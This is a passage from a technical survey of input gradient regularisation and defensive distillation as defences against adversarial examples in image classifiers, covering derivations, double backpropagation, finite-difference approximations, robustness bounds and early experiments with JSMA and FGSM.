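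By this reasoning, a defence against L-infinity attacks should penalise the L1 norm. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the squared L2 norm, although FGSM is an L-infinity attack. Penalising the L2 norm still limits the L1 norm, because the L1 norm of a gradient with $N$ entries is at most $\sqrt{N}$ times its L2 norm. But for a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{N}$ is about 55, so this limit is loose. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in experiments that training with one norm also protected against attacks in others. Lyu and colleagues preferred the L2 penalty, arguing that the L1 penalty doesn't treat all directions in pixel space alike and that the L-infinity penalty acts on only one pixel at a time.

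The derivation also connects the penalty to adversarial training. Suppose the training loss is the average of the loss on an image and the loss on the same image after the worst small change. To first order this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(x) + L(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_q\big) = L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_q.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that, for small budgets, training on an even mixture of unmodified images and FGSM examples amounts to an L1 penalty on the input gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. The two methods differ more as the budget grows, because the loss is no longer close to linear over the larger distance. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can account for this curvature, whereas the penalty uses only the gradient at the training image.

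### Why the penalty is often squared

The expansion produces a plain norm, yet Drucker and Le Cun's successors mostly square it. Finlay and Oberman give a justification. A fixed budget is arbitrary, they point out, because an image may resist every change within it and give way to one only slightly larger. They replace the limit with a price. The attacker may make a change $v$ of any size but pays for it in proportion to its square, and so maximises

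$$L(x+v) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\|v\|^2,$$

where a larger $\rho$ makes changes cheaper. Write $G$ for the dual norm of the input gradient. A change of size $r$ in the worst direction raises the loss by about $rG$, so the attacker's gain is $rG - r^2/(2\rho)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $r = \rho G$, and the gain at that point is $\rho G^2/2$. Training against this attacker means minimising

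$$L(x) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*^2,$$

with the star standing for the dual norm.

Curvature can be included too. If bending of the loss can add at most $Cr^2/2$ to the rise, the same calculation gives an upper limit of the same form, with $\rho$ replaced by

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho C},$$

as long as $\rho$ is less than $1/C$. (Finlay and Oberman print the curvature term without the half, but their formula for $\lambda$ requires it.) Beyond that point changes are so cheap that the limit becomes infinite and the calculation tells the defender nothing. Nobody needs to know $\rho$ or $C$ in practice, because both are absorbed into a $\lambda$ chosen by trial.

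Squaring the gradient norm $G$ gives the most influence in training to images around which the loss is steepest, and little to those around which it is already flat. The derivative of $G^2$ with respect to the weights is $2G$ times the derivative of $G$, so the penalty on an image whose gradient norm is 10 affects the weights ten times as strongly as the penalty on one whose norm is 1, other things being equal. Without squaring, the two images would have the same effect.

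### Double backpropagation

Training requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, but the penalty is itself made of derivatives with respect to the pixels. For the squared L2 norm,

$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|_2^2 = 2 \sum_j g_j \, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta \, \partial x_j}.$$

The second derivatives on the right form a table with one row per weight and one column per pixel value. For a network with a million weights and CIFAR-10 images, the table would have about three billion entries. As Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, point out, training never needs the table itself, only its product with the vector $g$, which is far cheaper to compute. Double backpropagation obtains this product exactly:

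1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run backward to the pixels to get the input gradient $g$, and record every operation of this backward pass, since its result depends on the weights.
3. Compute $\lambda\|g\|_2^2$ and add it to the loss.
4. Run backward again from this total to the weights, through the forward pass and through the recorded backward pass.
5. Update the weights.

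An example with one weight and one input can be checked by hand. Let the model's output be $wx$ and its loss $(wx - y)^2/2$, with $w = 1$, $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. The output is 2, the error $wx - y$ is 1, and the loss is 0.5. The input gradient is

$$g = w(wx - y) = 1,$$

so the penalty $\lambda g^2$ equals $\lambda$. The weight appears twice in $g$, once in front of the bracket and once inside it. Its derivative is therefore

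$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial w} = (wx - y) + wx = 1 + 2 = 3,$$

and the derivative of the penalty is $2\lambda g \times 3 = 6\lambda$. The ordinary loss contributes $x(wx-y) = 2$, so the optimiser moves $w$ against a total gradient of $2 + 6\lambda$.

Modern software has made the hand calculations of 1991 unnecessary. Varga and colleagues write the penalty in a single statement of TensorFlow code. But recording the backward pass means the computer must track more operations, and Ross and Doshi-Velez noted that some software did not support second derivatives for every operation.

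Gradient descent works on the assumption that the penalty changes continuously with the weights, but ReLU units, which most image networks use, can make it jump. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so the network's logits are made of flat pieces joined at edges. Their derivatives stay constant within a piece and jump when a unit switches on or off, which a small change to the weights can cause. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems that they could trace to these jumps, and speculated that the penalty is close enough to continuous. Smooth activations avoid the jumps and also affect how robust the trained network is.

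### Finite differences

Ororbia and colleagues avoided second derivatives by measuring how the weight gradient changes over a short step. They computed it at the training image $x$ and at a nearby point $\hat{x} = x + \phi v$, then divided the difference by $\phi$. The direction $v$ is the derivative of the penalty with respect to $g$, which is $2g$ for the squared L2 norm and the vector of signs of $g$ for the L1 norm. In the example, $v = 2$, so $\phi = 0.005$ moves the input from 2 to 2.01. The weight gradient rises from 2 to 2.0301, so the estimate is $0.0301/0.005 = 6.02$, close to the exact 6.

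Combined with the ordinary loss, their update follows the gradient

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Big)\nabla_\theta L(x) + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat{x}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ counts as a fixed image even though the network's weights helped to determine it. With the L1 penalty, $\hat{x}$ is an FGSM example with budget $\phi$. Setting $\lambda = \phi$ removes the first term and leaves training on FGSM examples alone, and $\lambda = \phi/2$ gives the even mixture. Ororbia and colleagues used this to argue that several earlier defences, including adversarial training as Goodfellow and colleagues practised it, were all forms of gradient regularisation. What the penalty adds is the freedom to choose the two numbers separately. Adversarial training can push harder only by moving the image further, but a regulariser can combine a tiny step with a large weight.

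Finlay and Oberman take differences of the loss instead. Their procedure for the squared L2 penalty is:

1. Run the image forward and backward to get the input gradient $g$.
2. Divide $g$ by its length to get a direction $d$ of length 1, or set $d$ to zero if $g$ is zero.
3. Detach $d$, which means telling the software to treat it as a fixed list of numbers and forget how it was computed.
4. Form the shifted image $z = x + hd$, with $h = 0.01$.
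5. Compute the loss at $x$ and at $z$, and from these the penalty $\lambda\big((L(z) - L(x))/h\big)^2$.
6. Run backward once from the loss plus the penalty to the weights, and update them.

The slope of the loss along a direction $d$ of length 1 is $g \cdot d$, which equals $\|g\|_2$ when $d$ points along the gradient. The squared quotient therefore approximates $\|g\|_2^2$. The shift is far too small to count as an attack. A shift of length 0.01, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about a twentieth of a brightness step.

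The direction $d$ has to be detached because it depends on the weights through $g$. Otherwise the last backward pass would have to go through the calculation of $g$, which is double backpropagation again. Detaching $d$ loses very little accuracy. Since $d$ always has length 1, a small change in the weights can only rotate it, and because $d$ already points in the steepest direction, a slight rotation leaves the slope $g \cdot d$ unchanged to first order. The error from detaching $d$ therefore vanishes as $h$ shrinks.

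In the one-weight example $d = 1$ and $z = 2.01$. The loss is 0.5 at $x$ and $1.01^2/2 = 0.51005$ at $z$, so the quotient is 1.005 where the exact gradient is 1. Differentiating the squared quotient with respect to $w$ gives

$$2 \times 1.005 \times \frac{2.0301 - 2}{0.01} = 2 \times 1.005 \times 3.01 \approx 6.05,$$

and the penalty contributes about $6.05\lambda$, compared with $6\lambda$ from double backpropagation. With a step of 0.001 the figure would be about $6.005\lambda$.

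Finlay and Oberman consider the remaining error useful. The quotient exceeds the true slope by about $h/2$ times the curvature of the loss along $d$, which accounts for the extra 0.005 in the example. Minimising the quotient therefore also penalises upward curvature near the image, whereas an exact gradient penalty measures only the slope. With a step as short as 0.01, this curvature penalty is weak. Scaling $d$ to length 1 limits the error, because otherwise the steepest images would get the longest steps and the least accurate estimates. The method also runs faster than double backpropagation, especially on larger networks.

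For L-infinity attacks, Finlay and Oberman replace $d$ with the signs of the gradient divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. The slope along this direction is $\|g\|_1/\sqrt{N}$, so their "squared L1 penalty" is actually the squared L1 norm divided by $N$. On CIFAR-10, a nominal $\lambda$ of 1 puts a weight of only 1/3,072 on the squared norm. Their algorithm also multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$, although the objective in their text has $\lambda/2$. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula alone would train with a very different penalty.

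### Related penalties

All the penalties above act on the gradient of the loss, which can be zero even when the output is still sensitive to the input. In the one-weight example, training could settle at $w = 0.5$, where the output equals the target. The input gradient $w(wx - y)$ is then zero, but the output still changes by 0.5 for each unit change in $x$. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, raise this objection to the original method and instead penalise the L1 norm of the gradient of each class output. Finlay and Oberman incorrectly cite this paper as an example of a penalty on the loss gradient.

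Penalties of this kind act on the full Jacobian of either the probabilities or the logits, and usually equal the sum of its squared entries. Computing every row takes time proportional to the number of classes, which would be too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Varga and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the logits by random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, adding up the products, and taking the squared length of the gradient of the sum. Averaged over the random numbers, the result equals the sum of the squared entries of the logit Jacobian.

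Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, penalise differences between class outputs. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty averages

$$\|\nabla_x f_l(x) - \nabla_x f_m(x)\|_2^2$$

over all pairs of classes $l$ and $m$ and all training images, where $f_l$ is the output for class $l$ before the softmax. An attacker has to change which output is largest, and a change that raises all of them equally achieves nothing. The full-Jacobian penalty punishes such harmless changes, but the cross-Lipschitz penalty doesn't.

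Curvature penalties discourage the input gradient from changing quickly as the image changes. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. They then penalised curvature directly and reported robustness on a par with adversarial training.

A local-linearity penalty measures the gap between the true loss at a changed image and the first-order prediction,

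$$\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\big|,$$

usually at the $\delta$ within the budget that makes the gap largest. It allows the loss to be steep as long as it is straight, so it needs a separate term to keep the slope small. Finding the worst $\delta$ also takes a search with several gradient steps, which brings back much of the computation that a plain gradient penalty avoids.

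## Theory: what a small input gradient guarantees

Input gradient regularisation makes the loss change more slowly around the training images. A defender, however, cares about the distance from an image to the nearest altered version that the network gets wrong. Finlay and Oberman derived two lower bounds on that distance. In both, a small gradient guarantees a minimum distance only if other conditions also hold.

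### Two lower bounds

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss at image $x$ with its correct label. Both bounds need a threshold $\ell_0$ such that the network is always right when its loss is below $\ell_0$. For cross-entropy the threshold can be $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, because a lower loss means that the correct class has more than half the probability. A change $v$ that causes an error must therefore raise the loss by at least $\ell_0 - \ell(x)$.

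The first bound uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss, the smallest number for which the loss never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. If $v$ causes an error, then

$$\ell_0 \le \ell(x+v) \le \ell(x) + L\|v\|,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\|v\| \ge \frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x)}{L}.$$

$L$ is the largest value the input gradient's dual norm takes at any input, including inputs that look nothing like a photograph, so a large gradient at a single input weakens the guarantee for every image.

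The second bound uses the gradient at the image itself and adds an allowance for the loss not being straight. Let

$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup_{x,\ \|v\| \le \varepsilon} \big( \ell(x+v) - \ell(x) - v \cdot \nabla \ell(x) \big),$$

the most by which the loss can exceed its first-order prediction within a distance $\varepsilon$. For any $v$ shorter than $\varepsilon$, Hölder's inequality gives

$$\ell(x+v) \le \ell(x) + \|v\|\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon).$$

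Now suppose that

$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*} \ge \varepsilon.$$

Then the right-hand side of the previous line is below $\ell_0$ for every such $v$, and no adversarial example lies closer than $\varepsilon$.

A large gap, a small gradient and a small error term $\omega$ are together enough to guarantee robustness. Ordinary training widens the gap by lowering the loss on correct labels, and the penalty shrinks the gradient. An exact gradient penalty does not directly reduce $\omega$, which can be large in a ReLU network because the loss may be flat at the image and climb steeply just beyond the nearest boundary between two of the network's linear pieces.

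If the loss is smooth and its curvature never exceeds $C$, then $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is at most $C\varepsilon^2/2$, so lowering the curvature tightens this bound. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) proved under idealised assumptions that larger learning rates lead ordinary training to solutions with lower input curvature. However, they studied whether explanations of a network's answers stay stable under attack, not whether the answers do.

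### Why the bounds are only estimates

Nobody can compute $L$ or $\omega$ exactly for a network of realistic size. Computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-complete even within a small neighbourhood of one image, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025). Finlay and Oberman estimated both numbers by sampling. They recorded the largest gradient norm, or the largest error, in each of many batches of images, fitted an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and used a value far out in its tail as the estimate.

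*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) explains that a guarantee needs a number known to be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. An estimate from samples can be too small because the samples may miss the point where the function is steepest. Finlay and Oberman therefore call their bounds heuristic. For a regularised CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, their second bound put the error rate at no more than 55.30%, but their attacks caused errors on 58.69% of images.

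The estimates still indicate which bound is tighter. Finlay and Oberman calculated them with a different loss, the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct class, whose threshold is zero. On their most heavily penalised CIFAR-10 network, the first bound gave an average distance of 0.30 in the L2 norm and the second gave 0.50, while the nearest adversarial examples they could find were 0.81 away on average. In the L-infinity norm, the first bound gave no guarantee.

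### A tiny gradient without any robustness

Logistic regression, the simplest classifier with two classes, shows what goes wrong when only one of the three conditions holds. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers according to its sign. Call the score the margin $m$ if the correct answer is the positive class, and its negative otherwise. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the L1 norm of the input gradient is

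$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

For example, if the margin is 2 and the weights have an L1 norm of 20, the loss is 0.127 and the gradient norm is 2.4. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the first-order estimate of the loss after the worst attack is $0.127 + 0.05 \times 2.4$, or about 0.25. The exact loss is 0.31, because the attack lowers the margin by $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, from 2 to 1. The estimate is a reasonable guide, but it is too low because the loss curves upwards.

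Multiplying the weights and $b$ by 10 doesn't change the sign of the score for any image, so every decision stays the same. The margin becomes 20, and the gradient norm falls to about 4 in ten million. An attacker still has to shift each pixel by $20/200 = 0.1$ to reach the decision boundary. At that distance, the first-order estimate of the loss is about 0.00000004, but the true loss is 0.69.

Both bounds can be calculated precisely enough for this model that they are guarantees. The largest possible gradient norm is $\|w\|_1$. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin never exceeds 1/4, so $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is at most $(\varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2/8$. The table also includes a model with its weights and $b$ divided by 10.

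| | Weights ÷ 10 | Original weights | Weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.000000002 |
| L1 norm of input gradient | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.0000004 |
| Distance guaranteed by first bound | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.0035 |
| Distance guaranteed by second bound | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.012 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the weights by 10 makes the gradient almost six million times smaller, but both guarantees get worse. The loss is flat at the image but very steep near the boundary, which raises both $L$ and $\omega$. A small loss gradient alone therefore does not show that a model is robust.

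Trained networks can end up in this state. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on images of voting ballots that often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. Their input gradients were zero, which the paper attributes to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, and using a loss based on logits avoided the problem. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), a defence that masks part of the input resisted standard attacks on the cross-entropy loss, but AutoAttack's version of PGD that uses a ratio of logit differences reduced its accuracy to close to zero. Adding a penalty on the logits and a consistency term raised accuracy under that attack substantially, but lowered it under the cross-entropy attacks.

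### Changing the temperature

Dividing the weights and $b$ by 10 has the same effect as running the model at a temperature of 10, and multiplying them by 10 the same effect as a temperature of 0.1. The table therefore also shows why changing the temperature guarantees nothing, since it changes the size of the input gradient without moving the boundary.

Finlay and Oberman use their first bound to explain this. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients but also pushes all the probabilities towards equality, which closes the gap. Lowering it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the Lipschitz constant then grows without limit. They conclude that the guaranteed distance goes to zero in both cases, which is true at low temperatures but not necessarily at high ones. In the logistic example, the gap and the gradient shrink in proportion at high temperatures, and the second bound rises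 almost to the true distance. Their practical conclusion still holds, because a tighter bound doesn't change the distance itself.

Defensive distillation has the same effect as lowering the softmax temperature, because the logits grow during training at a high temperature, which is then reset to 1. The small gradients that result are not evidence that the decision boundary has moved.

### Guarantees based on logits

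The difficulty with confidence disappears if the bound uses logits instead of the loss. Hein and Andriushchenko had proved such a result two years before Finlay and Oberman, and described it as the first formal guarantee for individual images. Suppose that the network assigns image $x$ to class $c$, and let $f_j$ be its output for class $j$ before the softmax. Choose any radius $R$. The answer stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

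$$\|\delta\|_p < \min\left\{ R,\ \min_{j \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\max_{\|u-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla f_c(u) - \nabla f_j(u)\|_q} \right\}.$$

The guarantee follows from Hölder's inequality. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the lead of class $c$ over class $j$, $f_c - f_j$, falls by at most the length of $\delta$ times the largest gradient norm of $f_c - f_j$ on that line. Class $j$ can overtake only if that product is at least as large as the original lead. The guarantee is capped at $R$ because the maximum covers only points within $R$ of the image, and $R$ can be chosen to give the best result.

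Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10, so the guaranteed distance doesn't change. For linear classifiers the guarantee is exact, and in the logistic example it gives 0.1 whatever the scale of the weights. The guarantee needs no separate error term for curvature, because the maximum over the neighbourhood already accounts for it.

This guarantee requires a true upper limit on the gradient throughout that neighbourhood. Hein and Andriushchenko found such a limit for kernel methods, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. Their technique extends to more layers in principle, but the computation grows rapidly.

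They also compared the distances guaranteed by global and local constants. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, the distance from the global constant averaged 13% of the distance from the local one. The two were closest for an unregularised MNIST network, where the figure was 69%. They explain that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant across large regions and changes sharply between classes. The global constant reflects only the sharp changes, so it misses the larger distances that a local constant can guarantee in the flat regions. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), certified local constants guaranteed distances 6.14 times as large, on average, as a simple global constant did.

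Another approach is to build each layer so that the network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1. The guarantee then depends only on the top class's lead over the runner-up. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, warns that training which ignores this lead produces guarantees that are correct but close to zero. A network whose output barely changes with its input also barely distinguishes between classes. The lead plays the same role as the gap in Finlay and Oberman's bounds.

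Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty is based on their theorem, but it averages squared gradient differences at the training images, whereas the guarantee depends on the largest difference in a neighbourhood of the image under attack. In their experiments, the penalty still increased both the guaranteed distances and the size of the changes attackers needed.

### Where gradient norms do predict vulnerability

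Gradient norms can still be useful evidence of robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, varying the training method and its strength, then attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever method had been used to train them.

These experiments also tested the prediction that one-step adversarial training and a gradient penalty are equivalent to first order. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy against the strength of training, the curves for the two methods nearly coincided. Penalties on the L1 and L2 norms were interchangeable once rescaled, because the two norms were almost perfectly proportional across networks, as expected if the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated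 random numbers of similar size. Even seven-step PGD training gave no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the penalties, so the researchers concluded that adversarial examples are mostly a first-order effect.

That conclusion is safest at the budget they used. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times larger, and the first-order approximation gets worse with distance. The close relation between gradient norms and vulnerability also depended on the networks sharing a design, and on none of them looking robust merely because its logits were inflated. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that rescaling all the weights changes the cross-entropy but leaves every decision the same.

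Gradient norms can also help identify which images are harder to attack. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) averaged the norm of each image's input gradient, measured after every epoch (one full run through the training data). Images with low averages tended to be typical examples of their class and to lie further from the decision boundary, and PGD attacks succeeded on fewer of them. Because the average includes early epochs, before the network has become very confident, it is probably less affected by the problem in the logistic example than a gradient measured at the end of training. This is a correlation, so a low average does not guarantee that any one image is robust.

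### How far does the penalty reach?

Papernot and colleagues objected that a gradient penalty constrains the network only very near the training images. In terms of the second bound, their objection is that the penalty does not constrain $\omega$, and mathematically they were right. Suppose that moving a distance $r$ from a training image changes the loss from 0.1 to $0.1 + 1000r^2$. The gradient at the image is zero, so the penalty is zero, but the loss passes the threshold of 0.693 at a distance of only 0.024.

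Finlay and Oberman's partial answer is that penalising a finite-difference slope also discourages a large $\omega(h)$, because the error in the slope is at most $\omega(h)/h$, where $h$ is the length of the step. But $h$ is 0.01 in the L2 norm, while a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than 170 times as far. The procedure also checks only one direction from each image. The theory does not ensure that control over such a short step extends to the distances that attackers use.

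The measurements are more encouraging than the theory. All the figures are sampled estimates in the L2 norm, for CIFAR-10 networks and the loss based on differences between class outputs:

| Training | Mean gradient norm | Error term at distance 0.5 | Error term at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.13 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
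| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The stronger penalty reduced the error term about as much as PGD training did, at distances 50 to 100 times the finite-difference step. This is good evidence that the regularised networks met the third condition reasonably well, but it doesn't show that finite differences were the reason, because Finlay and Oberman's comparison includes no network trained with exact double backpropagation.

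Finite differences don't address the second part of the objection, which is that the penalty acts on training images but attackers alter new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the difference grew during training as the norms fell on training images and rose on test images. They suggest that away from its training data, a network may become about as sensitive as it was before training. Networks trained with PGD were also affected, so adversarial training has the same problem. One remedy they found was to stop training early, because the last few points of accuracy came with a large increase in gradients and a severe loss of robustness.

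### Larger images, larger gradients

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the size of input gradients in an undefended network depends on the number of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the damage an adversarial perturbation does to a linear model is proportional to the number of inputs $d$, which assumes that the weights stay the same size as $d$ grows. But engineers start networks with random weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, because larger weights would make the signal grow from layer to layer.

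For a single neuron connected to every pixel value, each entry of the gradient is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$. An L-infinity attack with budget $\epsilon$ adds up $d$ such entries, so the output moves by about

$$\epsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same scaling holds at the start of training for deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, which add shortcuts between layers. An ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the theory predicts seven times the damage for the same change per value. Starting with smaller weights isn't a solution, because the signal would then shrink to almost nothing before it reached the output of a deep network.

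The theorem concerns untrained networks, so they tested trained ones on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to sizes up to 256 × 256 by copying pixels. After ordinary training, gradient norms still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, while accuracy on unmodified images stayed the same. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on $d$ and eventually removed it, with almost no loss of accuracy at first.

Copied pixels add no information, so this test is rather artificial. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution photographs in stages. Across a range of architectures, including some designed to be more robust, attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose. Each class also became more concentrated as resolution rose, which doesn't fit a geometric explanation that some theorists favour.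 They argue that nearly every point in a high-dimensional space can lie close to a boundary if each class is spread out widely enough. The mismatch makes the network a more likely cause, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had argued, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the question open.

A theorem from 2026 reverses Finlay and Oberman's conditions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks with random weights and two classes, where the sign of a single output decides the answer. They showed that three things are very likely to hold at a given image: the output is at most some constant $a$ in size, its input gradient has length at least $C$, and within a distance $2a/C$ the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$. The gradient's length therefore stays above $2C/3$ throughout that region. Following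 the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ moves the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. With some extra work, they proved that a single gradient step is enough.

The change has an L2 length of around $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, roughly one typical pixel value, though the attack can spread it over the whole image. In this proof, the nearly constant gradient helps the attacker because it makes the first-order prediction reliable. A small error term protects a network only if the gap is also large compared with the gradient. The proof requires smooth activations and a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't grow too quickly. It applies only to random weights, so its conclusion need not hold for a network trained to have smaller gradients.

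## Early tests with attacks not designed for the defence

The first experiments with defensive distillation and input gradient regularisation produced encouraging results. In both cases, the researchers tested the defence against attacks that they or others had already published, and counted how often those attacks succeeded.

### Distilled networks against JSMA

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a nine-layer convolutional network for each. They picked 100 test images at random from each dataset and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attacks per network. They used JSMA, an attack that four of the five authors had helped to invent. It set each chosen input value to a fixed high level and stopped if it needed to change more than 112 values.

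That limit of 112 pixels is 14.29% of the 784 in an MNIST image, and it comes from an experiment with people reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Participants recruited online read 95.3% of unmodified digits correctly, 90% when JSMA had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. An attack that exceeds the limit therefore risks changing which digit people see. The experiment covered only digits, but Papernot and colleagues kept the limit of 112 for CIFAR-10, where it allows changes to less than 4% of the 3,072 values.

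The success rate of the attack fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded, MNIST | Attacks that succeeded, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

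The MNIST figure for T = 100 is four successes in 900 attempts. From T = 20 upwards, the MNIST rates differ by fewer than ten successful attacks, while the CIFAR-10 rate keeps falling. The paper's text gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures (89.9% for ordinary training and 16.76% for T = 20), but they support the same conclusion. Distillation at T = 1 left the CIFAR-10 network slightly easier to attack than ordinary training did, so training twice was evidently not enough by itself.

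At every temperature, the defended network's accuracy on unmodified images stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the undefended network's, and on CIFAR-10 it was sometimes slightly higher.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the protection to smaller derivatives, which they measured on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average size of the derivatives was above 0.001 for 4,763 images in the undefended network and for 172 after distillation at T = 100. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images in the undefended network and for 7,908 in the distilled one. They described this as a reduction by a factor of more than $10^{30}$ and took it to mean that distillation had made the network smoother.

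The size of that factor is suspicious. Papernot and colleagues ran their computations in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$, so for nearly four images in five the attacker had practically no derivative to use. As the logistic regression example showed, derivatives this small can come from a network that is only more confident, not smoother.

They also estimated how much of an image an attacker has to change. For each test image, they took the smallest number of values that JSMA altered across the nine target classes, then averaged over all images. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels, about 12, to 14.08%, about 110. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.57%.

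These numbers are not strong evidence because JSMA is a greedy search that stops at 112 values and does not reliably find the smallest change. In the earlier JSMA experiments, failed attacks were counted as having used the maximum distortion. If Papernot and colleagues followed the same rule here, an average of 14.08% means that almost every attack reached the 14.29% limit. The average would then reflect how often JSMA failed, which the success rates had already shown, rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

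Papernot and colleagues accepted that distilled networks might be vulnerable to other attacks, including FGSM, but they didn't expect an arms race between attackers and defenders. They argued that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any network, and that it was unclear how an attacker could benefit from knowing that a defender used distillation. Carlini and Wagner (2016) rejected this argument in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They wrote that JSMA is strong enough to defeat undefended networks, but nobody had shown it to be optimal, and a defence that stops a suboptimal attack may not stop a better one.

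### The same network against FGSM

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported that defensive distillation also defended against FGSM. They used the same MNIST design, a perturbation budget of 0.3 and all 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against the undefended network. Against distilled networks, its success rate fell as the distillation temperature rose, and was below 1.5% at T = 100. They didn't report results for CIFAR-10 or for attacks with several gradient steps.

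A rate below 1.5% is surprisingly low, given that the distilled network in the original experiments misclassified about 1% of unmodified test images at T = 20. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 normally changes an MNIST image visibly, so even a robust network should make noticeably more mistakes than usual. One would expect a rate this close to the ordinary error rate if the attack had left most of the images unchanged. A comparison published the following year found that this does happen with distilled networks.

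### Four networks attacked with one another's examples

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared both defences, and adversarial training, on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J in many typefaces. For each dataset they trained the same small convolutional network in four ways:

- ordinary training;
- defensive distillation at T = 50;
- adversarial training, with a loss that averaged unmodified images and FGSM examples at a budget of 0.3;
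- input gradient regularisation by exact double backpropagation.

They measured accuracy under FGSM and a targeted version, the targeted gradient sign method (TGSM), which takes one step that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. In the digit experiments, the target was usually the next digit up, or 0 for a 9.

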